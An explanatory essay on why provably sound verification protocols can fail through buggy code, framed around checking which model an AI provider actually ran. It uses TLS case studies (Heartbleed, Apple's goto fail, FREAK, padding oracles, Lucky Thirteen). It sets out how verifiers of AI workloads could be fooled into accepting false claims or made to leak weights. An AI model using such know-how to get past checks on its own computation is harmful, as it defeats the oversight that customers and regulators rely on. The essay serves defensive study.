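# Sound Verification Protocols, Buggy Implementations, and the Verification of AI Compute

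## What a soundness proof covers and what it leaves to the implementer

A verification protocol lets one party, the verifier, check a claim that another party, the prover, makes about a computation. The prover usually has the large computer, the secret data, or both, and the verifier wants more evidence than the prover's word. Many such protocols come with a mathematical proof of soundness, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a stated, tiny probability. The companion property, completeness, means that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover presents it honestly.

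A soundness proof covers the mathematical protocol, but a program does the checking. Implementations have often accepted false claims or leaked secrets even when the protocol's proof was correct. Companies and governments now want to use such protocols to check what an AI provider's chips computed, but the programs that would do the checking are mostly prototypes.

### Who would check AI workloads, and how

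The customer of a hosted language model sends and receives text but cannot see the machine that processes it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money: run a smaller model than the advertised one, store its numbers at lower precision, skip some of its layers, or cut back the reasoning the customer pays for. Honest mistakes look much the same to the customer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors of Kimi K2, a model served by many companies, reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse measures of how the model called outside tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that blocked the most likely next words for weeks before anyone noticed. As a result, some replies to English prompts contained stray Thai or Chinese characters.

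If a rule lets a company release a model only after safety tests, the regulator needs to know that the model the public uses is the one the testers examined. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as one possible use of such checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind. Verification between states also faces a far stronger opponent. In the worst case considered in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, the prover is a government acting together with all its companies, and the verifier is a second government that would like to steal the first one's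 models.

Three technical methods recur across these uses. Researchers also work on others, such as analog sensors, which are on the programme of the *AViD Workshop 2026* on assurance of AI development.

Re-execution means running the claimed computation again and comparing the results. The verifier needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), the complete input, and the random seed that the provider used to pick words. A customer of an openly published model can get all of these, but a customer of a closed model never has them, as Song points out. For use between states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a verifier re-running part of the declared workloads in a data centre that both sides trust to keep the contents secret. Two honest runs can differ because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds its numbers,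 and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score how far the provider's output is from their own and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold calibrated on honest runs. This method has a measured error rate but no soundness theorem.

With a cryptographic proof, the provider sends the answer with a string of data that anyone can check against a public fingerprint of the weights. If the string reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, regards cryptographic proofs as the only kind of evidence that anyone can check later without the weights and whose guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. Solberg's system, also called Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference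 prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of Anthropic's prototype at 70 to 95 times. Sable's soundness theorem does not keep the weights secret, because soundness and secrecy are separate properties. The system is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that some 19,000 proofs would disclose a model's weights, so the present version suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

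Hardware attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which code a machine is running. The verifier checks the signature against a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it when one country or regulator wants to test another party's model. The protected part of the chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. According to Song, the verifier then has to trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware (the low-level software inside the chip), and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks of information through timing, power use or other by-products of running code. A customer checking a provider may well accept that. Cankaya thinks rival states will not, because they would have to believe that a commercial vendor could resist every government, including its own,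 so the architectures that researchers propose for treaties combine several methods.

### One protocol in full

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a large table of numbers. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on delegating this work to untrusted machines, gives a very short protocol for checking a matrix product, known as Freivalds' algorithm. The prover claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C. The verifier picks a list *r* of random numbers, one for each row of A. It multiplies *r* by A and the result by B, then separately multiplies *r* by C, and accepts if the two answers agree. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, so only remainders after division by *p* count.

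For 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, computing the product by the textbook method takes 125 billion multiplications, and the check takes 75 million.

If C is the true product, both routes compute the same thing and agree whatever *r* is, so the check is complete. For soundness, suppose first that C is wrong in a single entry of its last row. The two answers then differ by that error times the last random number, so they agree only if that number is zero, which has a chance of 1 in *p*. If a column has several wrong entries, the errors might cancel. But once the verifier has drawn every random number except one that multiplies a wrong entry, exactly one of the *p* possible values for the remaining number makes them cancel, so the chance of agreement is still at most 1 in *p*.

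With the prime that Solberg uses, about 2.1 billion, a false product passes one round of the check with probability at most 1 in 2.1 billion. Using several independent random lists reduces the error very quickly. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a paper on protecting models that run partly on someone else's machine, applies a version of the check to every layer of a simple neural network and bounds the error at L/*p*ᵏ for L layers, *k* lists and a prime *p*. With 64 layers, four lists and Solberg's prime, the bound is roughly 2⁻¹¹⁸.

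A proof of a whole model's run needs much more machinery, but the result has the same form. Solberg's bound for a single attempt is 2⁻¹⁰³, about 1 in 10³¹. Sable takes its random numbers from a hash function, which is public and scrambles its input, so a prover can privately try many times. Evaluating the hash *Q* times raises the bound at most *Q*-fold. After 2⁶⁰ evaluations, about a billion billion, the bound would still be about 1 in 9 trillion.

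Even the small proof assumes that the verifier draws *r* uniformly at random, that the prover chooses C before learning *r*, that the verifier has the correct A and B, and that the verifier's machine multiplies and compares correctly. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Here, that means the checking program, the compiler that translated it, the random number generator, the operating system and the processor.

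Solberg adds three things that the verifier of a model's output must get from a trustworthy source: a registry of fingerprints for the weights and other constants in the computation, the verifier's own conversion of text into the numbered tokens that the model reads, and a random value, chosen by the customer, that determines the model's random choices.

### From the theorem to the verdict

Getting from a theorem to a program that prints "accept" takes four stages, and each can fail in its own way. A mathematical model describes the parties and the attacker's powers. A written specification turns the protocol into exact instructions. Programmers write code from the specification, and somebody builds, configures and runs the code.

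A modelling gap is a real attack or behaviour that the proof's mathematical model leaves out. In the matrix protocol, the verifier outputs only accept or reject. A real verifier also takes a measurable time to answer, draws power and prints error messages. If secrets are involved, any of these may reveal them. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025), implementation flaws, including side channels, are often the main risk in deployed cryptography, ahead of weaknesses in the algorithms.

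Another well-known gap comes from the random oracle model, in which cryptographers treat a hash function as if it were perfectly random. Solberg's 2⁻¹⁰³ holds in that model. *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, a theoretical paper from 2000, describes encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a perfectly random function but insecure with any actual function. The schemes were designed to make this point, so they aren't evidence against any particular system in use. They do show that replacing the idealised function with a real one needs its own justification.

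A specification error is a mistake in the specification or an omission of something security depends on. If the instructions for the matrix check omitted the requirement that the verifier draw *r* only after receiving C, a programmer could follow them exactly and build something the theorem does not cover. The specification also determines which claim the verifier checks. Solberg includes in Sable's claim the rule for when the model stops writing, because otherwise every opening fragment of a genuine answer would also count as genuine, and a server could cut replies short. A proof system without that rule could have a correct soundness theorem, but for a weaker statement than the customer had in mind.

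Code that departs from a correct specification contains a coding error. One example would be a comparison that checks only the first entry of the two lists. Another was Heartbleed, a missing length check found in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that secures web traffic. Programmers look for coding errors mainly by testing. Solberg's test suite takes a small model, corrupts each message of a valid proof in turn, and confirms that the verifier rejects every corrupted version. It then tries a list of more deliberate forgeries. This is more testing than many projects do, but it covers only the false proofs somebody thought to write, while the theorem covers all of them.

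A deployment error occurs when someone builds, configures or connects correct code wrongly. An operator might leave on a development setting that skips the final comparison. Or the verifier might fetch the registry's fingerprints from the provider it is checking. Solberg explicitly rules this out, because a server that supplies the fingerprint of the constants can choose the constants.

These problems take different amounts of work to fix. Patching one program fixes a coding error, and correcting a setting may be enough to fix a deployment error. A specification error requires everyone who implemented the document to change their code, and a modelling gap can require cryptographers to prove a different theorem.

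### What a tiny soundness error is worth

Some invented numbers make the effect on the final guarantee plain. Let a protocol have a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and let there be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the verifier's code contains a bug that makes it accept anything. A false claim gets through if the bug is present, or if the code is right and the prover is lucky:

0.001 + 0.999 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

The second term, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, is negligible, so the bound on false acceptance is about 1 in 1,000. A better theorem that reduced the soundness error to 2⁻²⁰⁰ would not noticeably change it.

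The two probabilities also differ in kind. The soundness error is the chance that a false claim passes by luck in a single run, so checking the same claim twice with new random numbers squares it. The 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about one fixed program, based on the code and the people who wrote it, and nobody can calculate it for a new program the way one calculates a soundness error. Running the same program a thousand times does not reduce the doubt, because a bug would be there on every run, and a prover who found it could pass off as many false claims as they liked. A second verifier written by a different team would help to the extent that the two teams make different mistakes, but they would probably be reading the same specification. Bugs can also make a verifier reject honest claims, which between states could be mistaken for cheating. Cankaya leaves that problem to an agreed procedure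 for investigation.

All of this assumes that the design is sound. Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme for a developer to show that it had done the computation needed to train a model, had an unsound design. Its designers argued for it from experiments, and later researchers produced a counterexample. Fang, Jia and colleagues concluded in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness as unsolved. Even perfect code cannot fix an unsound design, but when a sound design is implemented badly, programmers still have a correct theorem to work from as they fix the code.

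A published proof is good evidence that a design is sound, but proofs can be wrong. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) lists several protocols that had formal security proofs but were broken by basic attacks, and attributes this partly to how few people check such proofs in detail. Cryptographers increasingly use computers to check them. Song tags each technical claim in *FlashProve-Next* to show whether it rests on a paper proof, a proof checked in the Lean language, an assumption, a measurement or an estimate, or is still open. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve has Lean proofs of soundness, completeness and zero knowledge for the protocol, while the C++ and CUDA programs that implement it are covered by tests.

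## Missing and wrong checks in TLS software

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has the same gap between theorem and code as FlashProve. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) lists proofs for several of TLS's methods for agreeing on a key, and notes that they apply to the design but not to the implementations. TLS software is much older and more widely used than any verifier of AI workloads, so researchers have had time to find and publish its faults.

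TLS gives a client, such as a web browser, a private connection to a server across a network that an attacker may control. The two sides set up the connection with an exchange of messages known as the handshake. In the version that matters most here, it runs as follows:

1. The client lists the cryptographic methods it supports, and the server picks one.
2. The server sends its certificate, a document in which a certificate authority vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain site.
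3. The server sends a temporary public key for this connection, signed with the private key that matches the certificate.
4. Both sides compute shared secret keys, and each sends a closing message with a check value calculated over all the earlier messages.

After that they exchange encrypted data. An older variant omits step 3, and the client encrypts a secret for the server with the public key in the certificate.

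The server is the prover, the client is the verifier, and the claim is that the server belongs to the named site. The client must check that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts and that the signature in step 3 is valid. Anyone can download a site's certificate, so only the signature distinguishes the real site from someone with a copy.

### Heartbleed

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) specifies the heartbeat extension, which lets either side of a quiet connection check whether the other is still there. One side sends a message with arbitrary data, called the payload, and a two-byte field that gives the payload's length. The other side sends back a copy of the payload.

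OpenSSL, which many web servers use, relied on the length field without comparing it with the size of the message that had arrived. If the stated length was too large, OpenSSL copied whatever lay next to the message in memory and sent that back as well. In its advisory, OpenSSL (2014) attributed the fault to a missing bounds check that could reveal up to 64 kilobytes of memory to a connected client or server. According to *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, an attacker could repeat the request until they got the secrets they wanted. The memory could hold passwords, private messages and the server's private key.

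The bug shipped in March 2012 and stayed in the library for just over two years. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable when OpenSSL announced the bug on 7 April. The range is wide because hardly anyone had paid attention to the heartbeat extension before then, and many sites installed the fix within hours. They calculated the upper figure by multiplying the share of sites that supported heartbeats two days later (60%) by the share of those sites that ran web server software known to be vulnerable (91%). The lower figure is based on older data about which sites supported the TLS versions that OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats. At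 least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable. About 2 million HTTPS servers were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, when the team began scanning the whole internet.

The heartbeat specification by Seggelmann and colleagues requires the receiver to silently discard any heartbeat message whose stated length is too large. Heartbleed was therefore a coding error, and the fix added the missing length check.

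No theorem about the handshake covered this code. These theorems concern an attacker who can read, change and inject messages while two parties agree on a key. Their model omits heartbeat messages, because the extension is a separate protocol that runs on top of the encrypted connection. It also omits computer memory, where a private key might lie near an incoming message. The theorems assume that the server keeps its private key secret, so a program that leaks the key violates that assumption without disproving them. Seggelmann and colleagues wrote that their extension introduced no new security considerations. That may have been fair for the protocol as specified, but every program that adopted the extension also gained new code for handling messages from strangers.

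Most web servers did not need the heartbeat code because, as Durumeric and colleagues point out, ordinary TLS runs over a transport layer that can already detect whether the other side is present. Operators could not turn heartbeats off in a configuration file and had to recompile the library instead.

### One duplicated line in Apple's code

In February 2014, a few weeks before Heartbleed, Apple released an urgent iPhone update with little explanation. Adam Langley's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, traces the problem to a single line in SecureTransport, Apple's TLS library.

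The faulty function checked the signature in step 3 of the handshake. It did a series of calculations, each followed by a "goto fail" line that sent the program to the end of the function if the calculation had failed. The programmer, or perhaps the editing software, had duplicated one of these lines. The copy had no condition attached, so the program always jumped to the end without checking the signature. Because the last calculation had succeeded, the error variable still held the value for "no error", and the function reported success for every signature it received. It would also have reported success if the signature had been missing.

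An attacker on the network could present a site's real certificate with a temporary key of their own, and the client would accept the key. The bug affected most software that used TLS on Apple's systems, but not Chrome and Firefox, which used another library.

Ordinary tests could not catch this bug. They connect to an honest server, which sends a valid signature, so a client that skips the check accepts it just as a correct client does. Such tests measure completeness. Measuring soundness requires a dishonest server, and normal TLS software will not act as one because it is written to follow the protocol. According to ImperialViolet, a test for this bug would have required a completely separate TLS implementation with options for sending invalid handshakes. Langley set up a public test site that sent the correct certificates but signed with an unrelated key, and any client that loaded the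 page had the bug. He also found that the compilers GCC and Clang gave no warning about the unreachable code, even with the option meant to turn on all warnings.

The error variable held "success" until some step replaced it, so skipping the steps had the same result as passing them. Other programs of that year had the same weakness. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues mention in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* that GnuTLS, another TLS library, treated certain errors in reading a certificate as successful validation. The scanner that Durumeric and colleagues used to look for Heartbleed marked each server as safe by default and left it marked that way when a test timed out. They estimate that this hid between 6.5 and 10.5% of cases. A verifier that starts from "reject" and changes its verdict only after the last check has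 passed would turn many such errors into false alarms, which people notice.

### Messages in the wrong order

TLS offers many methods for agreeing on a key, each with its own sequence of messages. A program that supports several of them needs a state machine, the code that tracks which messages have arrived and which may come next. The TLS standard gives the permitted sequences but does not define a state machine that combines them, so each team of programmers has had to design its own.

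Beurdouche and colleagues use an invented example to show how this goes wrong. One method expects message A and then B, and another expects C and then D. To reuse existing code, a programmer lets the client accept A or C, followed by B or D. Both methods now work, but the client also accepts A followed by D, which belongs to neither. When it does, it is running a protocol that nobody designed or proved anything about. If C carries the server's signature, the client also skips its most important check, which is verifying that signature.

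To look for such errors, Beurdouche and colleagues wrote FlexTLS, a tool that can send well-formed messages in any order. They built it on miTLS, a TLS library with a machine-checked proof. They altered valid sequences by leaving out a required message, switching to a message from another method, or repeating a message, and then checked whether the program on the other side stopped with an error, as a correct program should. The table gives the number of forbidden sequences that exposed a bug, out of the number tried.

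| Library | As client | As server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| GnuTLS | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| SecureTransport (Apple) | 3 of 83 | not tested |
| NSS (Firefox and others) | 9 of 83 | not tested |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |

The counts are a poor measure of danger, since many of the accepted sequences led to no attack. OpenSSL and SecureTransport have some of the lowest counts in the table, but both had one of the most serious flaws. The team found serious flaws in six of the eight libraries they tested and turned them into ten practical attacks, which they published in 2015 under the name SMACK. Of the other two libraries, GnuTLS had one minor deviation and miTLS had none.

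Java and CyaSSL clients let a server skip messages, including the signed one in step 3. As with Apple's duplicated line, a network attacker could then pose as any site by presenting a copy of its certificate. Similarly, Mono and CyaSSL servers that logged clients in by certificate accepted a client that presented somebody else's certificate and left out the message proving that it held the matching key.

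FREAK, the best known of the attacks, stems from pre-2000 US export rules, which limited exported software to deliberately weak 512-bit keys. By 2015 mainstream browsers no longer offered the weak methods, but TLS libraries still contained the code for them. OpenSSL, SecureTransport and Mono clients accepted the message that carries a weak key even during a normal handshake, where the standard forbids it, and used that key instead of the strong one in the certificate. More than a quarter of HTTPS servers still supported the export method. An attacker could make such a server send a weak key, then work out its private half within hours on rented computers. The check value in step 4 did not prevent this, because an attacker who has broken the key can compute it. Microsoft's and IBM's libraries had the same flaw, and the vulnerable clients included most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop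 ones.

The proofs had missed all of this because they typically concern a client and a server that support one fixed sequence of messages, as Beurdouche and colleagues explain in the 2015 version of their paper. A program that combined several methods could be insecure even if each method was secure by itself. Accepting a forbidden message is a coding error, but it was an easy one to make because the standard didn't specify how to combine the sequences. FREAK also needed a deployment error, an obsolete option that the server's operator had left on.

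Fixing one bug in a library gives little evidence about whether others remain. The 2015 paper also tested OpenSSL 1.0.1g, the release that fixed Heartbleed, and found that it mishandled 14 of the 94 sequences when running as a server. OpenSSL's developers later rewrote the state machine from scratch, partly in response to this work.

### Certificates that no honest authority would issue

Checking a site's certificate is complicated because the client has to follow a chain of certificates and enforce every restriction in it. An intermediate authority usually issues the site's certificate, a larger authority issues the intermediate's, and so on up to a root authority that the client already trusts. Each certificate may carry restrictions, such as an expiry date, the purposes for which its key is valid, or a limit on how many further authorities can come below it in the chain.

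Before 2014 the libraries' own tests barely covered their certificate-checking code. Brubaker and colleagues counted 54 test certificates for NSS, 44 for OpenSSL, and 9 each for CyaSSL and MatrixSSL, most of them well formed. They instead collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet, broke them into parts, and recombined the parts at random into 8,127,600 new ones, which they called frankencerts. Nearly all had oddities that no honest certificate authority would produce, but programs could still read them as certificates.

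The harder problem was knowing which frankencerts a library should accept. A program to decide this would have been another implementation of certificate checking, with new bugs. The team instead used differential testing, which means giving the same input to several implementations and investigating every disagreement. Across eight TLS libraries, they found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement and traced them to 15 underlying causes.

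MatrixSSL accepted certificates in an outdated format that cannot mark who may act as an authority. Anybody with a valid certificate of that type could therefore issue certificates for any site that MatrixSSL would accept. GnuTLS's programmers meant to accept the old format only for root authorities that the user had installed, but a mismatch between two settings in the code made GnuTLS accept it for any authority. No real certificate in the collection triggered that bug, so connecting to every site on the internet would not have revealed it. Some libraries also gave misleading reasons for correctly rejecting a certificate. When a certificate was both expired and vouched for only by its owner, NSS reported only that it had expired, a warning that users tend to click through.

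*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method with AI agents. A language model proposes a change to a valid message, an ordinary program builds the altered message, and every library under test receives identical bytes. The model then uses the results to choose what to try next. Anyone can reproduce a disagreement between libraries, so nobody has to trust the model when it reports a bug. Chai tested 47 libraries in total, covering certificates and two formats for proving that a user has logged in, JSON Web Tokens and SAML. With 1,500 certificates, it found 147 patterns of disagreement, twice as many as the best earlier tool had found with about 500,000.

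Chai found over 100 vulnerabilities and lesser security bugs. The evidence is strongest for the 16 in libraries, which the researchers confirmed themselves. Most of the others are in applications built on those libraries, and the team was still investigating them when it published. In every library finding, the software accepts an input it should reject, such as an invalid certificate chain or a forged token.

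The most serious bug was in wolfSSL, a library that runs in billions of devices and was called CyaSSL in the older studies. To check a site's certificate, wolfSSL temporarily adds the intermediate certificates sent by the other side to its list of trusted issuers. It should remove any intermediate that doesn't lead back to a trusted root, but in some cases it left one on the list and then accepted the site's certificate because of it. The maintainers reproduced the bug within about ninety minutes and fixed it in version 5.9.2. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently audited the same code without reporting the bug. When the researchers asked two AI coding agents to look for it in the source code, one found it once across all its runs and the other never did, so reading the code was a much less reliable way to find this bug than comparing behaviour.

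Differential testing cannot find a mistake that every team has made, and a new protocol with one prototype has nothing to compare it with.

A second group of Chai's findings involved library behavior that not everyone would call a mistake. Villa and colleagues give an older example from 2018. The standard for web tokens allows a token to contain the public key for checking its own signature, and a library called node-jose used that key by default. Its developers expected applications to decide which keys to trust, but application developers assumed that any verified token was trustworthy. An attacker could therefore sign a token with their own key, include that key in the token, and pass the check. Solberg's rule that a verifier must never take its fingerprints from the provider it is checking guards against the same confusion.

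### Leaked secrets and false acceptance

In Heartbleed, unlike nearly all the other cases, no check returned a wrong result. Servers with the bug still proved their identity correctly, and clients were right to accept them, but the servers were leaking their private keys. Apple's duplicated line caused the client to accept an impostor and send it whatever the user typed, though nothing leaked from the client's memory.

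Systems for verifying AI can accept false claims or leak secrets, and these failures harm different parties. A false acceptance hurts the verifier, such as a customer who pays for a model they did not get or a government that believes an untrue declaration. A leak mostly hurts the prover, whose model weights or private data pass through the software that produces the evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which a trusted data centre re-runs part of a country's workloads, so that data centre holds secrets too. A government that feared a bug like Heartbleed there would have reason to refuse the inspection, even if the protocol were sound.

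Testers can find a false acceptance by submitting false claims and reading the verdict. A leak does not show in the verdict, so they have to examine everything else the program sends out, including its replies to malformed requests.

An attacker who had obtained a server's private key through Heartbleed could produce a genuine signature in step 3, and even a client with no bugs would accept it. Installing the fixed version of OpenSSL did not protect servers whose keys had already leaked, so operators also needed new keys and certificates. Durumeric and colleagues found that, of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73% installed the fix within about a month but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the same private key, which left them exposed if that key had leaked.

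A company can replace a leaked key, but it cannot undo a leak of model weights, because whoever copied them can keep using the copy. False acceptances are sometimes easier to repair. If the verifier has kept the evidence, it can run the corrected program on the old claims and find out which were false.

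## Padding oracles: attacks on what the proof did not model

TLS servers have also leaked secrets through the way they rejected bad messages. The rejection varied with the secret data inside the message, so an attacker who sent enough bad messages could work out that data. The servers were right to reject the messages and, unlike with Heartbleed, sent out none of their memory. TLS's encryption method had a correct security proof, but the proof's mathematical model left out the padding that real messages need and the different ways a real server can fail.

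### Padding and the order of the steps

After the handshake, client and server usually encrypt their data with a block cipher, which works on blocks of a fixed size. Blocks are 16 bytes in AES, the most common cipher, and 8 bytes in the older triple DES. Few messages fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds extra bytes, called padding, in a format that lets the receiver find and remove them. In TLS, the value of every padding byte is the number of padding bytes minus one. A single padding byte has the value 0, two padding bytes both have the value 1, and so on.

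Versions of TLS up to 1.2 can link the blocks in a mode called CBC. Before encrypting a block, the sender combines it with the previous encrypted block by XOR (written ⊕), which flips each bit of one input wherever the other has a 1. Let P be the blocks of the message, C the encrypted blocks, and E and D encryption and decryption with the shared key:

Cⱼ = E(Pⱼ ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁)  and  Pⱼ = D(Cⱼ) ⊕ Cⱼ₋₁

The second equation implies that anyone who flips a bit of Cⱼ₋₁ in transit flips the same bit of Pⱼ, even without knowing the key. CBC therefore does not stop people from altering a message, although it hides the contents.

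To detect alterations, the sender also computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that depends on the data and a second shared key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) compared how three popular protocols combined encryption with a MAC. IPsec, which protects traffic between machines at the network level, encrypts first and computes the tag over the encrypted data. SSH, used for remote login, computes the tag over the original message and sends it alongside the encrypted one. TLS and its predecessor SSL compute the tag over the message, append it, and encrypt both.

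TLS adds the padding after computing the MAC, so the MAC does not cover the padding. The receiver has to decrypt the message, read the padding to find where the message ends, and only then check the MAC. By then it has already acted on bytes that anyone on the network could have altered. Langley wrote in ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) that authentication should always come after encryption, and that TLS did them in the wrong order.

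### What Krawczyk proved

Canetti and Krawczyk had already shown that encrypting first and then authenticating is secure with any good encryption method and any good MAC. Krawczyk showed that this isn't true of the order TLS used, which was to authenticate first and then encrypt. His counterexample was an encryption method that keeps messages perfectly secret when used alone. It writes each bit of the message as two bits before encrypting, and it has two ways of writing a 1. An attacker who alters one of these pairs and sees whether the receiver rejects the message learns the original bit.

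He also proved that TLS's order is secure if the encryption is CBC with a good block cipher, and concluded from this that the common implementations of the time were safe.

The proof uses a model of secure channels that he developed with Canetti. In this model, the attacker controls the network, can alter, inject and replay messages, and can take over some of the parties. To test secrecy, the attacker names two messages, the sender transmits one of them, and the attacker tries to guess which. The channel is secure if no attacker can guess noticeably better than chance.

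Krawczyk's central step was to show that an attacker cannot produce a new encrypted message that the receiver will accept. The receiver therefore rejects every altered message, and the attacker learns nothing from a rejection they could already predict. The attacker's chance of success is at most Q²/2ˡ plus terms for the chance of breaking the MAC, where Q is the number of encrypted blocks and *l* is the block length in bits. For AES and 2⁴⁰ blocks, about 18 terabytes of traffic, the first term is 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 1 in 280 trillion.

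In this model, every message is an exact multiple of the block length, so there is no padding. The receiver also has only one way to reject a message. Krawczyk warned that the result was fragile because an innocuous-looking change to the encryption step could be fatal, and he mentioned padding as a common reason for re-encoding messages before encryption.

### A yes-or-no question, asked 2,000 times

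A year later, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* described what happens when a receiver discloses whether the padding was valid. Cryptographers call anything that responds to an attacker's queries an oracle, so such a receiver became known as a padding oracle.

Suppose an attacker has recorded an encrypted block and sends it to the server after another block they chose. The server decrypts the recorded block, XORs the result with the attacker's block, and looks for padding at the end. It usually finds none, but the attacker can vary the last byte of their own block, and one of its 256 possible values produces a valid single byte of padding. When the server's response reveals this, the attacker knows the last byte's value after the XOR and can undo the XOR to find its value before. This takes about 128 tries on average. The attacker can then find the other bytes of the block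 in a similar way.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible 16-byte blocks, far too many to guess. The oracle lets the attacker confirm one byte at a time, so the tries for each byte add up instead of multiplying. At an average of 128 tries per byte, a 16-byte block takes 2,048 tries and an 8-byte block takes 1,024.

The MAC works correctly throughout. The attacker does not need the server to accept a forged message, only to learn why it refused one.

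TLS 1.0 had separate error messages for failed decryption, which included bad padding, and for a bad MAC. Either error ended the session, and the next session used new keys, so an attacker could make only one wrong guess per session. Vaudenay therefore thought the attack was not very practical against TLS. WTLS, a variant for early mobile phones, was more vulnerable because it sent the padding error as an unencrypted warning and let the session continue.

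Krawczyk's theorem remained true. When Vaudenay broke a different encryption mode, which Bellare and colleagues had proved secure, he explained that his attack did not refute their proof because it used side-channel information that their model did not give the attacker. The same reasoning applies to Krawczyk's proof, whose model omitted padding. TLS also had a specification error, because the standard left the padding outside the MAC and specified different error reports for padding and MAC failures.

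### Repairs that left a smaller leak

The obvious repair was to send the same error message in both cases. SSL 3.0 already did so, but Vaudenay doubted that this would stop an attacker from telling the failures apart. A server that stops as soon as it finds bad padding answers sooner than one that goes on to compute a MAC. OpenSSL issued an advisory about such timing attacks in 2003. A participant in the mailing-list discussion that followed pointed out that, because of TLS's order of operations, a program cannot verify the MAC before handling the padding. Programmers therefore had to hide the result of the padding check. The standards for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 advised them to compute a MAC even when the padding was wrong, so that both cases would take about the same time.

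In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that the part of TLS that protects data met a strong definition of security, assuming an attacker could not tell why decryption had failed. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan showed with their Lucky Thirteen attack that real implementations violated this assumption even when they followed the standard's advice.

The MAC in TLS uses a hash function that processes data in 64-byte chunks. The more padding the receiver removes, the less data it has to hash, and for certain message lengths this means one fewer chunk. According to AlFardan and Paterson, hashing one chunk takes a few hundred clock cycles, or roughly a tenth of a microsecond. The 13 in the attack's name is the number of header bytes that TLS includes in the MAC, which happens to produce the message lengths needed for this difference.

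A network adds far more noise than that, so the attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. Recovering one block took about 2²³ sessions (8.4 million) from a machine on the target's local network. An attacker who already knew one of the block's last two bytes needed only 2¹³ sessions (about 8,200) for each further byte. The secret has to appear at the same place in every session, but some applications automatically reconnect and resend a password or login cookie. AlFardan and Paterson recovered full blocks from OpenSSL and up to four bits of a byte from GnuTLS. They did not consider the attack in that form a significant danger to ordinary users. They attributed it to a flaw in the TLS specification, because every implementation that complied with TLS 1.1 or 1.2 was vulnerable.

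OpenSSL's developers responded by making both the running time and the memory access pattern independent of the padding. The change took about 500 lines of new code, and Albrecht and Paterson, in *Lucky Microseconds*, doubted that many programmers outside a small group of experts could understand it.

Amazon tried something simpler in s2n, a TLS library that it released in June 2015. Its core had about 6,000 lines of code, compared with 70,000 for OpenSSL's implementation of the protocol, and s2n had gone through three outside security evaluations. To protect against Lucky Thirteen, the code tried to equalise the work done for the MAC and waited a random time of up to 10 seconds after any error, as AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explained on its security blog.

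Albrecht and Paterson got past both. To equalise the work, s2n always gave the hash function the same number of bytes, but the running time depends on how many 64-byte chunks the function processes, which can vary even when the number of bytes doesn't. The random delays were far larger than the leak, but their timer worked in steps of about a microsecond. The leak was smaller than one step, so it could still be detected in the remainder after dividing the total time by the step size. Amazon's programmers switched to counting chunks and used a finer timer, although their first fix for the MAC code still leaked. Amazon said that it had never used the vulnerable version in production, according to Packet Storm's *Researchers Poke Holes In Custom Crypto Protecting AWS*.

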